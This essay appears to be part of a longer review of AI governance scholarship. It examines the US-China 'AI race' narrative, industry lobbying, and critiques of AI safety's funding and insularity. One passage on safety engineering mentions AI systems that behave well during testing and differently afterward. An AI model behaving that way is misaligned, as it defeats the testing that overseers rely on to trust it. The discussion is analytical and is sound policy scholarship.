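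Lucy Suchman rejected both the description of AI development as a race and the goal of winning it. *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021) introduces her as an anthropologist of science and technology at Lancaster University who has long studied how people work with computers and how armed forces fight. The National Security Commission on AI published its final report on March 1, 2021. Later that month, *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Suchman, 2021) listed assumptions on which she thought the commission's recommendations depended. She wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry, and she was on the institute's advisory board.

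Suchman first questioned the idea that national security comes from military advantage and that military advantage comes from dominance in AI. The second step can fail because an army with the best algorithms may not organize itself to use them, as happened with German radar in 1939. The first can fail because a country that gains a real advantage can still end up less safe through the security dilemma, so the standard theory of security studies supports Suchman on this point.

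In another essay, for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Suchman argued that automated data analysis would worsen military operations that already rely on profiling and fail to respect the laws of war. She urged Americans to challenge claims that an AI arms race is inevitable, and to spend the money on diplomacy, social justice and environmental protection instead. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, she also called for eventual demilitarization.

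Suchman argues well against the commission's certainty. Her argument is less useful to an official who agrees that arming can make a country less safe but fears that holding back alone would be worse. The usual answer to that fear is arms control, which requires both sides to take part.

### Defense analysts who rejected the label

Some of the strongest objections to the phrase "arms race" came from think tanks. In April 2018, Elsa Kania, a CNAS analyst who studied Chinese military writings, argued in Defense One that the pursuit of AI was more than an arms race. She warned that automation could destroy jobs and increase inequality within and between countries, and that this could have wider effects on security than AI weapons. She still called AI a strategic technology and pointed out that the United States, unlike China, had no strategy for it.

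Michael Horowitz took a middle position in CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (September 2018). He wrote that an AI arms race was coming, but not the duel between the United States and China that the media expected. Because AI is software with many uses, he predicted many separate arms races, some involving violent non-state groups.

Paul Scharre criticized the race frame most strongly. He had already called the arms race narrative mistaken in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). In a June 2021 article available on the CNAS website, he quoted Roff approvingly and argued that the frame "fails to match reality" because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon.

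Budgets are a rough test of his view, because scholars usually recognize an arms race by unusually fast growth in military forces or spending. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI accounts for about 1% of the American defense budget. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that use the technology best. But Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This growth rate looks more like an arms race, although AI's share of the budget looks nothing like one.

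Scharre still feared that countries that believe they are in a race will cut back on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Suppose a navy planned to test an autonomous patrol boat for two years, but deploys it early because it hears that a rival will have one in a year. If the boat then fires on a ship near a disputed island, the other government will have trouble telling an accident from an attack. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worried about the effects of believing there is a race. Suchman could accept all this and still object, because she opposes most military use of AI and better testing would only make that use safer.

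These analysts qualified what they said about an AI arms race, but they sometimes used the phrase so prominently that many readers probably forgot the qualifications. *Killer Apps* had the subtitle "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", and *The Algorithms of August* opens by saying that an arms race is coming.

Other writers used the frame with fewer doubts. *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019) described military AI as fast becoming a main potential source of instability and great-power competition, although it found that AI by itself still had few strategic effects. An article in The Conversation stated the race as fact in its title, *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons*. The notes to CSET's *Mainframes*, which examined how people framed AI, listed Roff and Kania alongside an author who insisted that the AI race is an arms race. Chatham House (2023), a British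 foreign policy institute, listed the idea that AI development is a race among states as one of the dominant assumptions it thought policymakers should question.

Security analysts disagreed about the "race" label. Most of those who rejected it still believed that states were competing and wanted to make the competition less dangerous.

### The "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He concluded that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

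*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but that hardly anyone outside the West promotes the stronger forms of the race narrative. On this view, people in the West use the narrative to justify progress at all costs, many of its most prominent proponents gain from it through investments or looser rules, and the race toward AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

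This criticism is narrower than the one in the 2018 paper. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls only one belief a fiction, that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, and China can compete hard in chips, exports and military technology without holding it. Evidence that Chinese leaders care about AI therefore does not refute him. He would be wrong if they had organized their policy around reaching AGI first.

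The works that support Ó hÉigeartaigh come from a fairly small group. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with him and two others. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung had already denied that an AGI race was under way. The agreement among these works shouldn't count as several independent findings, but readers can check the Chinese plans that the Transformer article describes.

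### China's plans and spending

Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative as the most comprehensive blueprint for China's national AI strategy and reports that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative promotes the use of AI across industries, and its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and cope with an aging population. This is close to the policy that Ding's theory of diffusion would support. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, contains a cautious line about exploring "development paths" for general AI. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

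According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like software with many uses than a machine that outperforms people at everything. American readers may therefore think a Chinese plan that uses the term is more ambitious than it was meant to be.

Spending also suggests that China is not racing the United States to AGI. The Chinese company Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer also finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to pool the country's computing power, which a national project to reach AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They point out that the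 US government has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it consistently believed it was in such a race.

Some evidence supports the race frame. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes an April 25, 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master high-end chips and basic software, though he also warned of "unprecedented risks". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Works on this subject also cite the Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment, Chinese advice to AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States, and an October 2025 NBC story headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

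Published plans cannot settle the question, because a government that wanted to reach superintelligence first might not announce it, especially while it still depended on foreign chipmaking machines. The spending figures are ambiguous too, because the chip controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that both industry constraints and Beijing's policy explain why Chinese developers focus on efficiency and wide adoption. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* similarly attributes Beijing's talk of cooperation to both conviction and diplomatic strategy.

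American officials disagree about what winning the race would mean. According to Transformer, some of Biden's officials believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, which would make the race a contest for customers with no end date. A writer for the Lowy Institute accepted that Chinese laboratories are close behind but doubted that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, and saw no clear end point to the competition.

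On the available evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China has not been running a national race to superintelligence. China and the United States do compete over AI, as he accepted in 2018. The word "race" misleads mainly because it suggests a finish line and a single winner.

### Whether talk can start a race

This claim describes a security dilemma that starts with rhetoric. An American official says China is racing, Chinese officials respond by expanding their program, and the American official cites the expansion as proof.

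Parts of this sequence have happened. In 2017, China's State Council cited foreign AI strategies as a reason for haste, and Americans then cited the State Council. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

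The story describes how the words could matter inside China, but it is a single remark, reported by an American who dislikes the race frame. Nobody has shown that a particular Chinese decision would have been different if Americans had used other words.

The effects of policy are easier to see than those of rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese retaliation keep making each other worse. An October 2025 essay in Phenomenal World argued that Biden's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But a Chinese company that can no longer buy chips has a reason to develop its own, whatever Americans call the competition. These cases are evidence about the effects of race rhetoric only if that rhetoric helped produce the controls, which also had other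 causes.

The critics' claim that China isn't racing also weakens their claim that talk of a race tends to start one. Americans have been talking this way since 2017, so if such talk had a strong tendency to start a race, China should be racing by now. The critics can reply that the effect may come later, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the narrative takes hold.

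The critics could also look for the effect in the United States, where politicians from both parties talk about beating China. In a Senate hearing in May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to win the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". *Against the new space race* names pressure on governments to regulate less as one of the main problems with such talk. A country can give up safety rules because it wrongly believes that a rival is racing, so one side's belief is enough to cause some of the harm that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described. It is impossible to say how many rules Congress would have passed without the China argument, since many companies and politicians opposed regulation for other reasons.

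### Who spread the idea

The idea of an AI race came from outside security scholarship. Philosophers in Oxford published a mathematical model of one in 2013. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, reported on an early workshop about avoiding a race, whose participants included Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and researchers from Tokyo and Beijing. They worried that developers would ignore safety in their hurry and that most people would not share in the benefits. The Future of Life Institute asked how teams around the world could develop safety standards together, and in the same passage described companies in China as trying to catch up with Western ones and perhaps "beat" them.

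*AI Nationalism*, published in 2018 by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was another influential version of this argument. It predicted that faster progress in machine learning would create instability between countries. Expecting states to compete did not require training in international relations.

Companies then found the idea useful. Transformer collected many examples, and several of them concern money or regulation:

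| Year | Who used the race argument | What they wanted or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors | Fewer limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said California's AI safety bill would help China | Defeat of the bill |
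| 2025 | OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan | Faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules, among other things |

An American official who looked into Altman's story about China later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise finds that people acting for the industry have been the main users of the arms race idea since the mid-2010s. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in tough policies exaggerated foreign threats. They take the comparison from Jack Snyder, a scholar of international security, so the field has also given critics a theory of how such stories spread.

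*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) connects the arms race narrative with older anti-Chinese racial rhetoric and the idea of a clash of civilizations.

But think tanks contributed to the race frame. In 2017 CSIS and the defense contractor Booz Allen published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that called the moment at least as important as the space race. The National Security Commission on AI, whose vice chair had run CNAS, told Americans to worry about China's progress. Paul Triolo, who had translated a Chinese white paper with Ding, wrote in "A Costly Illusion of Control" in *The Cairo Review* that a zero-sum view of AI had taken hold in Washington, including at most of its think tanks.

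The defense that security scholars studied races in order to prevent them fits much of the academic work. Dafoe asked how to avoid or end a race, and the mathematical models show the conditions under which competitors can be careful. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about rhetoric applies whatever the scholars intended, because others can take the word "race" from a warning and use it to argue for moving faster, as a company lobbying against a safety bill could.

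Security scholars and analysts seem to have done more to make the idea of an AI race respectable than to start it. A senator who hears about a race from a chief executive may suspect a sales pitch, but she has less reason to suspect one from a former deputy defense secretary. Measuring how much this mattered would require records of who persuaded whom, and the published evidence is mostly public statements.

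### Governments and companies

The charge of state-centrism is partly true. Zwetsloot (2018) organized much of his reading list for newcomers under headings such as bargaining, verification and enforcement, signaling, and deterrence, all of which describe what governments do to one another. These headings suited his subject, AI and international security, but students who started there would have read about companies mainly as things that governments control or compete for.

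Dafoe's agenda was more balanced. It begins with a laboratory close to superhuman AI, and it treats firms, researchers and the public as political actors. Dafoe also asked when a government might close AI research and take control of it in the name of national security. He did not predict that this would happen by a certain date, so events can show whether it was sensible to give the possibility so much attention, but they cannot prove him simply right or wrong.

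Some people in Washington wanted the government to take a leading role. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Two years later, companies still build the leading American systems, and the administration's AI Action Plan proposes fewer regulations on them. China hasn't centralized its computing power either. Research has become less open since 2018, but largely because companies stopped publishing it.

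Governments have mostly acted outside the laboratories, by restricting the sale of chips, subsidizing factories, buying military software and advising researchers against travel. Scholars of state rivalry were well prepared to understand these measures, which can be powerful, but less prepared for a government that sees AI as vital to national power and still leaves its development to private firms.

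In September 2026 some of these firms asked for a slower pace. On September 12, Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier." He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, and Sam Altman agreed with him, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Their companies had earlier used rivalry with China in their arguments, and *Against racing to AGI* cites both men for the view that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

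Trump was unmoved. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report of September 14 in which he said controlling AI required only a smart president, and quote his view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Industry was also divided. In August, Zuckerberg had called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

Most early models of an AI race would not have predicted this quarrel, because they treated each country as a single player. A single player cannot include both companies that ask to slow down and a president who refuses. The 2013 model of several competing teams fits better, because a team can be a company. Ding had similarly objected to treating China as a single player.

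The same events also show why governments remained important. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and Amodei could not arrange cooperation between countries himself. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do internationally. They still describe the parties to a possible race as "presumably the United States and China".

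In spring 2026, Transformer mentioned reports that the U.S. and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next meeting is due by November. Washington calls the exchange the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement issued the next day calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

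## Criticism: harms, publics and countries left out, and a narrow network

Only two governments will take part in that dialogue, although people in almost every country use AI. A second group of critics says early AI governance left out people whom AI was already harming, countries outside the great-power contest, and engineers who had spent decades making dangerous machines safer. They also suspect that the participants were too close to one another to notice who was missing.

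Few of these critics mention international security studies. Most blame effective altruism or the AI companies, so it isn't obvious how much of the criticism applies to the scholars and analysts who came from the security field.

### Harm that was already happening

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who helped show that commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. She criticized effective altruism in WIRED in late 2022, soon after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had given heavily to the movement's causes. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) describes the movement as overwhelmingly white and male and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. Gebru argued that its ideology was driving AI research and had created a race to spread harmful systems in the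 name of safety.

She and Émile Torres, who had spent ten years in this milieu, later traced the leading AI companies to a wider "bundle" of ideologies that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. In a podcast interview with Justin Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Torres argued that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence. That claim is hard to test because it concerns what people would otherwise have discussed. Even if Torres is right, the argument shows little about the political scientists, because the bundle doesn't include security studies.

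These critics have in mind people such as data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from. In the same interview, Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied Chinese technology policy and held a fellowship at CISAC, Stanford's security center, said that annotators earn very little and that the work exposes some of them to psychologically disturbing material.

The complaint about neglect is partly right. Dafoe's 2018 agenda has questions about inequality, surveillance and oligopoly, but no heading on discrimination. Surveillance matters there largely because it could help make a dictatorship permanent. Arresting a man because software mistook his face for someone else's is a serious injustice, but it would be hard to place among the agenda's four catastrophes.

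Dafoe openly chose to focus on extreme risks, partly because his effective altruist readers already did. This supports Gebru's explanation more than one based on his training, though his training may have made the gap easier to overlook, since scholars of war rarely study decisions about individuals. The AI researchers in the 2019 survey had different priorities, ranking biased court software well above rivalry with China.

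Some critics argue that attention to extreme risks makes present harms harder to regulate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, recommend focusing less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the social and technical conditions in which people use AI, because those conditions will shape any future. Someone who worries mainly about extinction could accept this advice, since a regulator that can't make a company fix a biased hiring tool will probably struggle to make it delay a dangerous model.

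It is much harder to show that one concern crowded out the other. Ahmed told Hendrix that officials lose time on speculative risks while putting off problems that have testable solutions. This is plausible because a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings. But nobody has identified an anti-discrimination law that would have passed if fewer people had worried about superintelligence, and companies had their own reasons to oppose such laws.

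### The money that went to ethics

Research on present harms had its own donors. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which two centers at Harvard and MIT ran together, had raised $26 million by 2017. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the philanthropy Luminate gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million.

Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the initiative for its funders. Between 2017 and 2022 it awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, who produced more than 250 publications. The initiative also supported a workshop on fairness in machine learning that grew into the field's main conference. One in four grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts, a New York City law on the oversight of police surveillance, or bias assessments at Amazon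 and the bank HSBC. Many of these claims come from the grantees, who had an interest in reporting success.

Early AI governance had money for ethics, though Open Philanthropy gave almost four times as much to CSET alone. Funding for the two camps also overlapped. The initiative gave money to GovAI and to DigiChina, which translated China's AI plan, and Hewlett also gave to CSET.

Ahmed has another explanation for why present harms got less attention in Washington. She thinks American policymakers fear losing their country's dominance, and link that dominance so closely to technological progress that they hear criticism of technology as criticism of America. Companies exploit this fear when they ask for lighter rules. If she is right, the demand for security research came from officials, and security analysts had an advantage because they already wrote about American power, while a study of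 annotators' pay would have given a Pentagon office very little to act on.

### Countries and publics as subjects

In RAND's work on nuclear risk, a group in California discussed an imagined war between India and Pakistan. SIPRI instead published essays on the subject by experts from the regions it studied. Both institutes specialize in security, so security training alone doesn't explain why some projects left out people from the countries concerned.

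Nuclear history also offers models from countries that had no nuclear weapons. Ireland began the diplomatic campaign that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and in 1967 Latin American governments, led by Mexico, signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Yet the best-known nuclear histories in early AI governance, such as the studies of the Baruch Plan and the Manhattan Project, are mainly about the United States and the Soviet Union.

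A security scholar could reply that in 2018 very few countries could build the most advanced AI or stop others from building it. An agreement that left out the United States or China would have achieved little. This is a good reason to study those two governments closely, but it doesn't justify denying people elsewhere a say in rules that would also affect them.

The ethics initiative did little better. Etulain and colleagues found that only six of its 39 grantees were outside the United States, with two in South America, two in Britain, two in Asia and none in Africa. All the government policy changes that grantees reported were local ones in the United States. The evaluation concluded that the initiative could have done more, given its international ambitions.

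How it chose projects helps explain this. The organizers wanted a "Silicon Valley mindset", which meant deciding quickly without a very formal process. Their own two centers received about $14.5 million. Another $8.1 million went to 29 awards that the director and the centers found mostly through people they knew. The open competition, which gave people outside their network the best chance, awarded $750,000, or about 3% of the total. This method could miss African researchers even if nobody intended to exclude them.

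Ahmed told Hendrix that researchers had written about "computing from the South" for years and repeatedly warned that ideas and systems from the United States cause problems when transplanted elsewhere. She thinks Americans often discount this work. Other governments come to summits in countries like Britain because the companies and researchers are there, even when, in her view, the meetings achieve nothing of substance.

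The public also appeared mainly as a subject of research. Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans what they thought of AI, but respondents could only answer questions chosen for them. They had no way to raise their own, such as why a landlord uses face recognition.

Jacob Metcalf, who studies AI at the research institute Data & Society, favors methods that let communities help design the systems they will live with. He told Hendrix that this is difficult because such methods depend on local knowledge and long conversations with particular groups, whereas companies offer one language model to the whole world. He and his co-author describe this conflict between participation and scale but don't claim to have solved it. Security scholars who expected national governments to speak for their publics had an easier method, but it works badly for people whose governments ignore them.

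### Safety as nuclear engineers understood it

Safety engineering, which aims to keep reactors, aircraft and weapons from killing people by accident, owes much to the nuclear programs of the Cold War. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, an AI Now Institute paper, that AI developers are abandoning the field's standards and using talk of a new arms race to justify this.

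Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. Starr lived through the nuclear arms race and thought President Truman was right to use atomic bombs against Japan. He still believed that in a democracy technical experts should only measure risks, while society decides which ones to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he compared with the risks people accept in everyday life.

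In simplified form, the traditional method has four steps:

1. Elected representatives and regulators decide how much harm society will tolerate from a particular use of a technology.
2. They turn this into a threshold. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 times that someone needs it, and the loosest allows one failure in ten.
3. Engineers search for ways in which this system, in this setting, could hurt someone.
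4. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold, which a regulator may use in deciding whether to approve it.

AI companies have borrowed these words but use them differently. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes a robustness target that developers set on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and West object that a safety case should prove that a system meets a target, not help set it. Otherwise the company chooses its own standard and then reports that it has met it. This criticism does apply to a security scholar, Dafoe, whose team's work led to the framework.

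The meaning of *red-teaming* has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organization notices and responds. AI companies use the term for prompting a model until it produces something harmful, which reveals little about how the model would perform in a command center. Khlaaf and West contrast this testing with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than a vehicle for general use on land, at sea and in the air.

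Khlaaf and West fear that armed forces will accept such tests as proof of safety. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate large AI models for military use. They say the task force looked at general capabilities and did not build on established safety practice. When it ended, the Pentagon created a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, warned that commercial models had inherent security weaknesses and did not recommend the models for operations.

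There is strong evidence that the definitions differ, since anyone can compare the documents, but weaker evidence that military standards have already fallen. Khlaaf and West describe programs that seem likely to lower those standards, but they do not identify a weapon that passed an easier test and then failed. They also quote Vice President JD Vance's statement that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and think vague talk of "alignment" made such contempt possible by separating safety from working machinery. That explanation is open to question, because a politician who wants to build quickly may dislike even precise safety rules.

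The older method also has limits. It works best when engineers can list what a component is supposed to do and count how often it fails, which is difficult for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks. It would also work poorly for a system that behaves well during testing and differently afterward, a possibility that Khlaaf and West treat as speculation. To address the first problem, they sensibly propose testing each military use separately and not deploying a model where nobody can show that it is safe enough.

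Security training is a poor explanation for the problem, since Danzig and Scharre both came from security and had warned about accidents. The nuclear field had produced both strategists and safety engineers, but researchers brought mostly the strategists' concepts into AI governance. Starr's practice of agreeing on a number in advance influenced them much less.

### Agreement among people who know one another

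Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, before FTX collapsed. The FTX founder's Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of these professors saw the money as just another grant and never asked what its donors hoped to achieve.

The resulting paper, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of an online journal. It looks at four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge:

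- web forums and career advice, through which newcomers find the subject and then a job;
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive;
- research papers on making AI safe;
- prize competitions, which reward people for working on problems the community considers important.

According to the paper, these practices reinforce one another. It opens with an imagined student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, discusses it on a forum and takes a job at a technology company because she wants to do good. There she reads more research from the same forums, still without having met anyone whose job is to doubt the premises.

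Ahmed and her colleagues call this an *epistemic community*, meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. Political scientists had already used the term for the experts who helped make possible the 1972 treaty on missile defense. Close agreement among those experts helped two hostile governments cooperate. The American and Soviet experts had different employers and opposing interests, so their agreement carried more weight than agreement among people with the same funder.

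In 2023 a Senate aide might have read a CSET report, a GovAI paper and a RAND study that all recommended paying attention to computing power. All three institutions had received money from Open Philanthropy, and some of the people involved had worked together, but she could easily have thought that the three had tested the idea separately. The advice might still have been right, but she would have needed to judge the argument instead of counting the institutions that supported it.

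The paper describes how the community works, but it doesn't measure how often outsiders make this mistake. It also deliberately leaves out a detailed study of other communities, so it can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Every academic field has favorite journals, conferences and donors. The special issue had its own unusual review process. Contributors reviewed one another's papers because mainstream venues had rejected some of them. Metcalf said he was proud of this "supportive" process, but a skeptic could object to it for the same reason that the critics object to safety forums.

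People inside the community have made similar criticisms. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a write-up of 17 interviews, respondents listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes, though the author warns readers not to give these results much weight. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers and funders often share offices, friends and former employers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million for work on "transformative AI" since January 2024. Many safety researchers publish online without formal peer review because their field can change a lot in three months.

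This last point applies less to the political scientists, whose careers still depended on peer-reviewed journals, than to the think tanks, which publish most of their work themselves. Some conclusions also have support from elsewhere. SIPRI, which had a different funder, agreed with RAND that fear of a rival's AI could be dangerous in itself.

Ahmed wants people in the community to disclose their funding, as scientists do when the tobacco industry pays for a study. She said she had seen forum posts in which people advised others not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Disclosure would help that Senate aide see how many separate sources she had, though it would not make the research more independent.

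### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that the same donor, Open Philanthropy, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's top lieutenants on AI legislation each had such a fellow. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal.

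The arrangement is legal because a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover the fellows' salaries, Lazzaro explains. Many sources in Politico's report still considered it a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics also feared that fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict the companies sooner.

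Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it trains people with technical knowledge and places them for one or two years in Senate offices, federal departments or think tanks such as RAND. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, had worked in Dafoe's group and at CSET. Jason Matheny once sat on its advisory board. Security scholars and analysts therefore helped build this route into government, although effective altruist money paid for much of it.

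According to a broadcast by The Young Turks (2023), Zwetsloot responded that Horizon did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held varied views on existential danger. If so, the program was not simply sending believers to Congress, but it may still influence which subjects offices study. Most fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, two fields in which Open Philanthropy feared catastrophe, and an office is likely to work more on AI if it has a free expert on the subject.

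Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told reporters that fellows should not work on policies their funder has an interest in. This rule would be clear, but it would exclude many people Congress needs, since most experts on advanced AI have worked for a company or a donor with a stake in the outcome. Congress could avoid the problem by paying for its own technical staff.

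The reporting shows which offices the fellows worked in, but not what they changed in any bill. Around the time of the report, Blumenthal was proposing licenses for AI developers. A licensing rule could restrain OpenAI or protect it from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply, so the proposal alone doesn't show whose interests the fellow served. Lazzaro reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, while Metcalf put the yearly spending of effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits on congressional fellowships at $10 million. Fellows had more direct access, though, because they worked inside congressional offices, while lobbyists had to ask for meetings.

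Influence is easier to document when insiders claim it. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny, by then RAND's president, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the next week. He was speaking to his own staff and may have been generous about their success, but he was in a position to know and wasn't trying to impress the public.

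### Attempts to bring ethics and safety together

By then many people divided the field into "AI ethics", which dealt with present injustice, and "AI safety", which dealt with future catastrophe. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose removing this division. They argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research, including a study of biased court software. They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Khlaaf and West would disagree on that point, since they want to restore the engineering meaning of "safety".

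Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, doubt that every difference can disappear. They distinguish four ways of dealing with the division:

| Approach | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks drive newcomers away |
| Disengagement | Avoid the dispute and call for technical work | Each side keeps a caricature of the other |
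| Compartmentalized coexistence | Attend the same conferences and divide up the topics | Nobody handles problems that belong to both |
| Critical bridging | State the disagreements and work on shared problems | Some differences may be impossible to bridge |

They prefer the last approach, which is close to what Dafoe recommended in his handbook chapter. To find shared problems, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already occurred, and the safety papers more with preventing risks from future capabilities. But both raised concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

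Their way of sorting papers affects the comparison. They took the ethics papers from two conferences, and most of the safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of organizations such as GovAI, RAND and the Future of Humanity Institute. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about an AI race counts as an ethics paper because it was presented at one of the conferences, although Ó hÉigeartaigh studied existential risk. Some of the overlap may therefore come from papers that would fit in either group.

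The shared concern with transparency could lead to technical solutions that serve both auditors and arms inspectors. An auditor who checks a hiring tool for bias needs to see data that the company would rather keep private, which is a smaller version of the verification problem in Dafoe's agenda.
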